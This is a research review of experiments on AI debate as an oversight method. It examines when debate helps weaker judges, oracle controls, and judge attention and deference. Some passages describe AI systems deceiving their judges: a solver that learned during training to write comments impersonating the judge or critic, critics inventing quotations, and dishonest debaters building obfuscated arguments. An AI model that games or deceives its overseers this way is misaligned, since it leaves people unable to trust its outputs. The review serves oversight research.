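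With only five cases, a measure with no connection to debate has a one in ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures. Elasky and colleagues considered at least four candidates: the judge's raw capability, the gap between checking and solving, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking behaviour. If all four were irrelevant and independent, the chance that at least one would produce this ranking is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

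Some of the apparent fit also follows from how the measures are calculated. The critic's advantage is the critic's score minus the lone judge's score, and the gain from the critic's opening statement is the score of a judge who has read it minus the same lone judge's score. In the three successful pairings, judges who read the statement scored within 3 points of the critic, so the two differences must be nearly equal. Both measures rank all five pairings in the same order. The gain from full debate over full consultancy uses a different baseline, and its ranking doesn't match the critic's advantage within the groups. Among the three successes, Opus 4.5 had the smallest critic's advantage and the largest gain from debate.

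The best evidence for the condition comes from an appendix experiment in which Elasky and colleagues gave the debate transcripts from the first coding pairing to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Its macro-F1 from the answer alone was 80, compared with 66 for the original judge, but its score after a debate was about the same as the original judge's (84 against 83). The benefit of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This result fits the condition, and unlike the comparison across pairings, the experiment holds the task and the arguments fixed. But it narrows the gap only by strengthening the judge, and a judge who already scores 80 has less room to improve, so the result fits the floor check in the previous section equally well. Nobody has run the matching experiment, with the judge held fixed and the critic made stronger or weaker.

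The judge's prompt also affects how much debate appears to help. The original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer and to construct its own test. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score from the answer alone rose from 66 to 75, and about half of the benefit of debate disappeared. A large part of the critic's 20-point advantage therefore came from instructions that had accidentally handicapped the judge. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, so no single prompt would have been fair to both models.

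The part about checking is weaker than the part about classifying. In each of the five pairings, either both parts hold or both fail, so the data can't show that both are needed. Checking also isn't strictly necessary for accuracy, since a judge who copied the verdicts of a critic with a 20-point advantage would gain about 20 points. Copying is dangerous if the critic might be lying, but the prompts in these experiments described a collaborative review in which the critic would lose by objecting to a correct solution.

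The measurement of checking is also uncertain. Only one model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' behaviour, reading 51 to 89 transcripts per cell of the table, and no human has yet confirmed its labels. The gpt-oss-20B figures are particularly odd. If that judge had stopped checking and deferred to a critic 6 points worse than itself, its score should have dropped towards the critic's 73, but it stayed at 79 after a full debate and 77 after the critic's opening. The judge may have done its checking in hidden reasoning. Elasky and colleagues note that their saved gpt-oss transcripts lack any reasoning the provider didn't return.

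A proper test would predict results that the researchers haven't seen yet. It would use new pairings and measure the critic's advantage on one set of labelled questions and the benefit of debate on another, so that luck in the judge's baseline can't inflate both. It would also pair strong critics with judges that rarely check, and mediocre critics with judges that always do, to separate the effects of the critic's strength and the judge's checking. Successes and failures should come from the same kinds of task, because so far both failures were on code and both puzzle pairings succeeded. More pairings would also help a great deal. If there were five successes and five failures, an irrelevant measure would have only a 1 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly.

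Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have since described the split differently in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that adds mathematics problems. They say that debate helps when the judge is above a capability threshold. The threshold can't be a solving rate on the experiment's own questions, because the two judges that gained on the puzzles solved a far smaller share of them than gpt-oss-20B solved of its coding problems. It might be closer to a leaderboard rank. On this account, the judge's general competence could matter more than the critic's advantage, but the five pairings can't settle which explanation is right.

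### When the answer key is wrong

Solving and classification scores both depend on the answer key. In an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges approved 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer.

Elasky and colleagues later traced that result to the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. In one, the test required a program to produce three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters wrote programs that gave each file its own name. The judge approved both programs, but they failed the test. Errors like this mark experts' correct answers as wrong, which makes the expert advantage look smaller than it is. This is one reason they moved to puzzles with a single correct grid and a coding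 set with better tests.

### Judges of four strengths

Kenton and colleagues varied the gap between debaters and judge by using four different judge models while keeping the same debaters, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, some with an article hidden from the judge and some without, and made about five million model calls.

The table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did alone and without the article. When answering alone, the last judge is exactly as capable as the debaters.

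| Judge | Debaters have a hidden article | Same information, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped even a judge as skilled as they were. Reading the article directly helped every judge more than debate did, including the weakest. On the one task that combined text and images, where the debaters and the judge had the same information and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

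Kenton and colleagues explain the second column by the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. They suggest that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to learn from copies of itself, so only the two judges in between are informative. This is plausible, but like the condition that Elasky and colleagues proposed, it is a post hoc way of sorting the results. It also leaves only one significant gain, and a simple correction for testing four judges would raise its p-value from 0.037 to about 0.15.

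Their design does contain a better way to vary the expert advantage. GPQA, a set of specialist science questions, appears in two versions. In one, debaters and judge see only the question and the answers. In the other, the debaters also receive an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so only the debaters' knowledge changes. However, the significance tests pool tasks by type, so this comparison isn't tested separately.

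Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters, giving five of them chess-style ratings based on head-to-head wins. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate judges, and the effect was clearer on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied little.

An error analysis suggests why skill was harder to pass on than information. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates from a logic task, the judge itself made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this information. Of the 12 debates from a set of questions about common misconceptions, six involved ambiguous questions.

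Asking judges to reason more doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before answering, accuracy usually fell or stayed the same. They suspect that weaker judges replaced the experts' better reasoning with their own. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3.5-35B, which sometimes invented a bug in a correct program after both debaters had agreed that the program worked.

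### Better experts and deferential judges

A large expert advantage can also make a protocol look better than it is. Kenton and colleagues studied open consultants, which chose the correct answer on 84% of the text-only questions without an article. Judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. A judge who always agreed would score 84% on these questions without catching any errors. When the same model faced an opponent, judges were a little less accurate if its answer was right, but much better at rejecting it if it was wrong.

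Jiang and colleagues measured a wide gap in accuracy between debaters and judges on the questions being debated, and still found little benefit from debate. They kept the 620 questions from three expert-level sets on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. On average, the weaker model of each pair answered 35.4% correctly, the stronger 64.6%, and the judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B) 19.6% when working alone. After a debate, the judges answered 49.2% correctly.

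The apparent 30-point gain came from narrowing the judges' choice to two answers. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. The arguments added nothing measurable on average. Judges did better, at 57.0%, when each expert made its case without seeing the other's.

Jiang and colleagues propose a method in which the experts try to resolve their disagreement and may change their minds. This method reached 62.1% accuracy. The experts nearly always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method assumes that experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so the 62.1% mostly measures how often two cooperative experts settle on the right answer.

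## Does the honest side win when it holds the truth?

Debaters who know more than the judge help only if the judge sides with the honest one. When one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. That rate doesn't show why the honest debater lost. The debater may have known too little or argued badly, or the judge may have missed a good argument.

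Giving one participant an oracle, a guaranteed source of truth, helps to show why the honest side loses. If it still loses, it was missing something other than what the oracle supplied.

### Four kinds of oracle

In the tree-building problem from the previous section, the subtree sizes of a three-node tree add up to at least 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. A critic has to convince the judge that the program is wrong.

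At minimum, experimenters can tell the critic the correct answer, that the program is wrong, and leave it to work out why. They can also give it the decisive evidence, an input on which the program fails, such as three nodes and a total of 4. They can go further and give it a ready-made best argument, in which a specialist explains that the smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and that the program accepts 4. The critic then submits this text unchanged. Experimenters can also give the judge verified facts, which are statements they guarantee, such as what the program prints when run on that input.

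| Oracle | Who gets it | Explanation that an honest loss rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Honest expert | The expert did not know which answer was right | The expert could not find or explain the reason, or the judge could not follow it |
| Decisive evidence | Honest expert | The expert could not find the evidence | The expert presented it badly, or the judge did not use it |
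| Ready-made best argument | Honest expert | The expert argued badly | The judge could not follow a good argument, the format left too little room for it, or the argument was weaker than the specialist thought |
| Verified facts | Judge | The judge believed a false statement about those facts | The facts were beside the point, or the judge drew the wrong conclusion from them |

When experimenters assign sides in a debate, they usually don't tell either debater which answer is correct, so a debater can be assigned the correct answer without knowing that it is correct. This knowledge matters most when a critic has to decide for itself whether to object. An objection to a correct solution can mislead the judge, and a critic that knows the true label has no reason to make one by mistake.

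### Running the control

1. Choose questions with a checked answer key on which judges do badly alone, and measure that floor.
2. Prepare the oracle for each question. Someone who did not prepare it should confirm that it settles the question.
3. Run each question as an ordinary debate and again with the oracle. Keep the opponent, the length limits and the time limits the same, and don't let the same person judge a question twice.
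4. Hide from the judge which side has the oracle, and randomise the order in which the sides appear.
5. Compare the honest side's win rates with and without the oracle, and with a pass mark chosen beforehand.

Suppose the honest side wins 60% of ordinary debates, 62% when it knows the answer, 65% when it has the decisive evidence and 93% when it submits a ready-made argument. These judges can recognise the truth when someone states it well, so the problem is how the experts argue, and a better model or prompt might fix it. If the honest side won only 66% with the ready-made argument, better experts would probably not help these judges under these rules.

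The control needs a fair number of questions. If the honest side wins 90 out of 100 debates, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The control is also easy to pass, because the honest side has help that it wouldn't have in ordinary use. A pass shows that the experiment can detect a win for honesty, but debate may not produce one without that help.

### Debaters with the whole story

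Hidden-story experiments resemble the evidence oracle. The honest debater can read the whole text, but has to find the decisive passage in about 28,000 characters.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when people did the arguing (84% against 74%) but not when GPT-4 did (78% against 80%). The difference with people arguing, based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, is barely significant (p = 0.04). That comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the team added consultancy only in June 2023, about four months after data collection began.

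GPT-4 had the same stories as the human experts, so a lack of information can't explain the null result, but it used them poorly. GPT-4 debaters gave the judge 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 in human debates, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges also gave them lower marks for engaging with the opponent's arguments.

The consultancy results show more directly that an honest expert with the full story can fail to convince a judge. Judges who questioned GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives a consultant away, while judges keep some doubt about an honest consultant who makes no obvious slip. Human consultants were much better liars and fooled judges 40% of the time.

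Michael and colleagues also read every debate between people that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, often several per debate. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 24 such debates.

| Cause | Share of lost debates | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
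| Judge stopped after one round, or immediately after changing sides | 33% | 8 |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 |
| The question was faulty or its official answer plainly wrong | 13% | 3 |

Michael and colleagues read this as encouraging, since better debaters would miss less evidence and a rule requiring one more round would stop judges from finishing early. But better debaters would also defend wrong answers more effectively. The tags are less reliable than an experiment, because the team knew which side had lost when it read the transcripts, and a missed quotation is easy to spot in hindsight. Giving the honest debater a ready-made argument in those eleven cases would have shown how many of them a better argument could have won.

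Some of the losses were probably due to the judge. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Two judges with an average success rate of 84% would get 36 in a row right about once in 500 tries, although a perfect run is less surprising when the pair is picked afterwards for having the best results.

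### An advantage for the correct answer

Khan and colleagues measured how much it helps a model debater to have the correct answer. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection for persuasive arguments, and gave each debater chess-style ratings. Every debater got one rating for when it defended the correct answer and another for when it defended the wrong one. If the first debater's rating is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, then

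chance that the first debater wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. The pattern held with three different judge models. When two copies of the same model debate, the honest copy needs a rating about 200 points higher to win 75.6% of the time, which was the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' best model judge.

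This is good evidence that lying was harder than telling the truth in these debates, but some of the advantage may come from the models rather than the protocol. Developers had trained all of them with human ratings that favour honest answers, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may work differently with deceptive models. Their consultancy results give some reason to worry, because when they selected consultants for persuasiveness, those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. In debate, the honest side's advantage grew under the same kind of selection, so having an opponent seems to matter.

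The honest debaters still lost some debates they could have won. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge decided wrongly, and the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had picked the wrong quotations. That fits the largest category in Michael and colleagues' analysis. A decisive-evidence oracle would have tested this explanation in both studies.

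### Facts for the judge

The quotation tools in these experiments provide a simple form of verified facts, since the judge knows that a marked quotation appears in the story. Khan and colleagues expect debate to depend on something like this. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't read the original could not expose it.

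A small experiment, described in a blog post, let the judge check some of the debaters' claims. Its author had a model write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, with 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one (8B). It could not see the description, but it could send a limited number of claims from the debate to another copy of the larger model, which looked them up and replied that the text supported, contradicted or didn't address each one.

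| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 98.1% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Smaller model | 81.4% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 77.0% | not run |

The figures are the honest side's win rates, from 318 debates per cell except in the last column, which has only 39. Having a few facts made judges worse. With the larger judge, the honest side's losses rose from about 6 debates to 28 after a single query.

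In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the lookup model answered that it was false. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and didn't mention a dispute, so the lookup model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". Because it makes such mistakes, the lookup model isn't an oracle. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole case. A lookup model that was always correct would not have prevented these mistakes.

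The experiment also had almost no room to show that facts help, at least for the larger judge, because the honest side already won 98% of debates without the queries. The post reports no accuracy for a judge who saw only the question and the two answers, so it's unclear how much of the 98% came from the debate. In the published example, the correct answer is full of specific figures and the wrong answer has none, which a judge might notice without the debate.

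### Measuring the reward for honesty

As the previous section showed with open consultants, a judge who always agrees with a capable expert can score well without catching any errors. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same point with maths questions, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time.

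They propose to measure how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, with the expert defending the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the expert's answer. The agent score difference is

score difference = log(probability when the expert defends the truth) − log(probability when it defends the falsehood)

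If the judge believes the honest expert with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probability is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the expert assigns probability 1 to both, so the difference is 0, even though the protocol would have scored highly on accuracy. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge, because the transcript is the same whichever debater is called the expert.

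In their experiment, they replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and so ranges from −2 to 2. They used 100 primary-school word problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the experts were stronger models, some with a calculator.

| Protocol | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One expert, one argument | 1.23 |
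| Consultancy, where the judge can ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Honesty had the largest advantage in debate, but the judge needed little help. Its score of 1.24 before anyone argued means it gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and debates with simultaneous speeches raised this to about 85%. With 100 questions and one judge, a gain of that size could easily change in a larger study. In consultancy, judges believed a consultant who defended the truth only 14 to 18 percentage points more than one who defended a falsehood, a much smaller gap than when they read a single argument and asked no questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself makes the judge easier to manipulate.

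The method relies on models lying reasonably well when prompted to. The team acknowledges this limit, which also applies to most debate experiments with assigned sides.

### Training a critic with the truth

None of the experiments so far train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes what happens when debaters train against a judge over many rounds. A Google DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model played both solver and critic. The solver answered maths questions similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a US school competition, and the critic read the solution and responded. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward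 was the rest. The team did not train the judge.

The comparison condition had no critic, so the solver only had to convince the judge. This condition carries the greatest risk of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at maths. To estimate the best achievable performance, the team trained another copy of the model with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge.

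| Condition | Best accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Solver trained with the judge alone | 72.6% |
| Solver trained with a critic and the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver trained with the answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate training reached 74.7%, which recovered about 45% of the gap between a model trained on the judge's votes without a critic (72.6%) and the ceiling (77.3%). Earlier studies measured the gap from the judge working alone, which here solved 66.7% of the questions. From that baseline, debate training would have recovered about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%.

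The 45% recovered share is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the share would be about two-thirds. The team pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. It cautions that this estimate is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same question are not independent.

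The team considers the later part of training more important than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the judge's votes tracked the truth less and less while the solver's reward kept rising. The solver learned to write comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling.

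Whether the honest side won depended on limiting the length of the critic's responses. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew longer and it won on almost every question. Most of the solutions were probably correct, since the solver starts only slightly below the judge's 66% accuracy, so the critic must have been beating correct solutions as well as wrong ones because the judge favoured long answers. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and took away reward when the critic exceeded them, which kept the game balanced. However, a critic with a real but subtle objection may not have room to explain it.

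Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to argue against every solution, but both critics ended up finding fault with almost everything, because they were rewarded only when the vote went against the solver. The team also told some solvers to give wrong answers, but training brought them back to about the same peak accuracy as the others.

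The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate, but it had not helped the standard judge, whose accuracy was already holding up.

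To find out whether the critic could do better, the team froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time with true labels. In one version, the critic acted as a judge, earned a reward for classifying the solution correctly, and learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones successfully. It improved only slowly at this task.

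This resembles the correct-answer oracle, except that the critic never saw the true labels, which were used only to determine its reward after it had finished writing. It therefore had to work out whether the solution was right before trying to convince the judge. The classification result shows that it could learn to do this, which suggests that the difficulty lay in persuading this judge. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too stubborn. Another possibility is that the critic could correctly classify an answer as wrong without being able to locate the mistake, and a judge has little reason to accept an objection that doesn't identify one.

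The judge's task may also have made true criticism less effective. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain an error and still end in the right number, so a judge who accepted the criticism might still have had to solve the problem itself.

### Honest experts who understood the answer

An early project at OpenAI gave the honest side nearly everything it needed. In the second half of 2019, as described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The best questions were those that the debaters understood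 deeply but that still confused the judges.

The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the conversation away from weak points. Sometimes the debater framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that frame.

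The honest side lost because of the debate's rules, not because of ignorance, so the team changed the rules. Debaters now had to break an argument into short claims, and each round focused on a single disputed claim. Under these rules, the dishonest debater could word a claim vaguely and decide later what it had meant. The team then let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which couldn't know what the opponent would later need to say.

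Knowing the correct answer may not be enough for an honest debater to win. The team dropped a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a loose spring toy, because it didn't expect debate to work on facts that people know only from observation. Videos showed beyond doubt what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a good explanation, so an honest debater would have had no argument for the correct answer.

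### Knowing the answer without knowing the flaw

The structured rules led to a harder problem, described in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) as "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so both know that the argument contains a mistake. Neither knows where it is, so the honest debater can only say that there is one.

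Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime. The honest debater gives a mathematical test that shows this and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but no one can tell which without knowing the factors, and finding them is far beyond anyone's computing power. The dishonest debater also insists that the honest debater's proof contains an error, though it can't say where.

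Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. The physics debates worried them more. A dishonest debater could support the wrong answer with a relevant-sounding claim that was about 50% likely to be true, then support that claim in the same way. Ten such claims, if independent, would all be true only about once in a thousand times. The argument would almost certainly contain an error, but the debater who built it would know no better than the opponent which step was false.

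Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help a judge much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random finds the error 2% of the time. An honest argument would always pass, so a clean result raises the judge's belief that an argument is sound only from 50% to about 50.5%.

Honest arguments can also be very long, because an expert may know an answer from experience or through concepts the judge lacks, and explaining it to a layperson can take many steps. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI system can become too long for even the system to write out in a form people can judge. Debate is supposed to avoid this by exploring only one path through the argument, but that works only if the honest debater knows which path leads to the mistake. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can in theory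 settle a very large class of problems when both sides play perfectly, but Barnes and Christiano note that such results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Theorists have since sketched a protocol meant to avoid the problem, but it requires the answer to be stable when the probabilities of individual steps change a little.

An honest expert who knows the correct answer can still lose a debate if the opponent's argument is obfuscated, so that the mistake in it is too hard to find. A failed control may therefore mean that debate really failed, even though the experiment was sound. To find out, experimenters can tell the honest side where the mistake is. If it now wins, the judge and the format are working, and the difficulty lies in finding the mistake. If it still loses, the setup is more likely to be at fault. Experiments on short stories are unlikely to reveal the problem of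 obfuscated arguments, because a single passage often settles the question without a long argument.

### How close the published studies come

None of these experiments includes the full control, in which an honest expert with a known-good oracle faces an opponent before the same judges as in the ordinary debates, though each has part of it. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave both sides the whole story and left them to find the evidence. Barnes and colleagues used honest experts who understood the answers, but kept improving the rules along the way and did not compare the results with debates between less knowledgeable experts. In a side test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet the correct answers, and it chose to defend the correct one every time. This shows that the model will defend the truth when it knows it, but not that it can convince a judge.

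A later reworking of Irving and colleagues' digit experiment has the cleanest evidence oracle. The judge, a small image classifier, saw 4 of the 36 squares in each picture. With random squares, it named the right digit 60.6% of the time. A program then tried all 58,905 sets of four squares and picked the set that made the judge most confident in the answer given by a classifier that had seen the whole picture. With those squares, the judge was right 99.2% of the time. Four well-chosen squares are therefore enough for this judge, and a debate that does much worse has failed to give it evidence that was available. But no opponent chose any of the squares, so the experiment doesn't test how the judge does when someone tries to mislead it.

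The DeepMind setup would need only small changes to run the control. The team already has a frozen judge, a critic and true labels. It could put the label in the critic's prompt, then add the location of the error, and measure the judge's accuracy each time. This would require no further training, and it would help to show whether the critic learned slowly because it couldn't find the mistakes or because the judge didn't respond to correct criticism.

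## Do the judges understand the rules and follow them?

An honest expert with a good argument can still lose if the judge misunderstands the task, isn't paying attention, or bases the decision on something other than the arguments. A judge can pass a check for one of these problems and still have another. For example, a judge who knows the rules may click through the questions to get paid, and one who reads carefully may favour whichever side wrote more.

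### Attention

Parrish and colleagues screened judges for their single-turn study with a reading test of five short passages and ten questions. Of the 400 crowdworkers who took it, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 of those went on to judge. During the experiment, about one task in ten was a catch trial, which looked like an ordinary question but had an obvious answer. In these trials, judges who saw only the story got a question they could answer by searching for a phrase. For the other judges, the researchers paired the wrong answer with snippets or an argument from a different question, which anyone who looked could see were irrelevant.

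The median judge got 88.9% of the catch trials right. The researchers barred anyone who fell below 60% after at least five catch trials in one condition, which removed 6.2% of the judges. This threshold was lenient, since someone guessing would get at least three out of five right half the time. But guessing could not have produced a median near 89%, so inattention is unlikely to explain why the arguments didn't help.

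The catch trials are weaker evidence that judges read the arguments. A judge could pass many of them by glancing at the snippets, and the short answering times suggest that many judges did little more than glance at the snippets on ordinary questions. Trials with only the argument out of place would have directly tested whether judges read the arguments, but Parrish and colleagues did not report any such trials separately.

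In the survey of 91 judges, 72 gave a clear answer, and 21 of those said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while. As a rough estimate, if arguments raised accuracy by 10 points for everyone who read them, the average gain across the 72 would still be about 7 points. The study instead found accuracy 2 to 5 points lower than with snippets alone, so skipping the arguments could have hidden a small benefit but probably not a large one, unless many more judges skipped them than admitted it.

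Judges who did use the material were partly swayed by the amount of it. Every 10 extra words in an argument raised the chance that a judge would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and every extra snippet raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so the preference for longer arguments mostly added noise.

### Misunderstanding the task

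Parrish and colleagues did not quiz judges on the rules in either of their studies, but they collected indirect evidence. In the single-turn study, judges saw whether they were right after every answer. If many had misunderstood the task at first, their accuracy should have risen sharply with practice. But it rose by about four points between the first ten tasks and the last ten, and the rise was similar in every condition.

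The two-turn study let judges abstain on a slider. In early rounds, judges were more confident than the researchers expected. Parrish and colleagues surveyed them, and 28 replied. Some had misunderstood the task and thought the goal was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Others understood that they could abstain but avoided it because they didn't like to seem indecisive.

The pay scheme gave judges little reason to change. A judge with no idea of the answer could expect 15 cents for abstaining and 12.5 cents for moving the slider one step towards a guess, so ignoring the rule cost 2.5 cents a question. Under the revised scheme, abstaining paid 20 cents and the same guess paid about 9 cents on average, so ignoring the rule cost about 11 cents. The researchers also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that they would not lose their place for abstaining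 often. Abstentions rose from 7–8% of judgments to 20–26%.

The check exposed the judges' overconfidence and the researchers corrected it, though we can't tell whether the money or the message made the difference. The arguments still had no significant effect on accuracy, so overconfidence did not cause the null result.

Researchers also screen judges to find ones who follow the rules. Parrish and colleagues tested 32 judges and kept the 16 who were most accurate once they could see the story, which risks biasing the result because the experiment also measures accuracy. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, selecting for agreement and the quality of their explanations rather than for correct answers. Explanations are better evidence than agreement that a judge engaged with the arguments, because judges who share a bad habit, such as trusting the longer speech, will also agree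 with each other. Neither method tests everything a judge must do under a protocol. Michael and colleagues' judges were capable readers, but some still lost debates by stopping too early.

### Trusting the model

In ordinary use, a model is usually right, which gives judges good reason to trust it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told judges that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Their first study had 192 judges and used specialist questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Judges gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model, then gave their probabilities again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite possibility reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

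Reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a drop in accuracy a third as large on the questions it got right would cancel the gain. Any protocol that makes judges more sceptical of a model that is usually right faces this trade-off.

In the second study, participants read the model's long answers and could look for evidence online. The model also gave one group guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, so judges who can check an answer won't necessarily change their minds about it.

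Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching data from Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right, both in the original data and in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit came from a simple strategy of answering the question if you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says.

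Judges who copy the model only when they don't know the answer can score higher than either they or the model would alone, without evaluating any of the model's answers. Suppose a judge knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives an average score of 62.5%. The model gets 70% right, and does equally well on the questions the judge knows and doesn't know. If the judge copies the model on the unknown half, the score rises to 50 + 35 = 85%, which is 15 points above the model. With a model that gets 95% right, the same strategy scores 97.5%, only 2.5 points above the model. An experiment with a weak model can therefore make human judges look like better overseers than they would be with a strong one.

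The reanalysis doesn't show that longer conversations cause mistakes, since people probably ask more questions when the problem is harder. It also covers only the exam questions, not the story task, where participants could search the text themselves.

### People who change their minds

Carro and colleagues measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general claim, such as that supersonic aircraft do or do not exist, and ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, one statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other is that it funded research into them and then gave up.

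Participants chose a general claim, then a specific statement, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each then read a single debate with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. Afterward, they answered a question about an uncontroversial detail as an attention check and chose a statement again.

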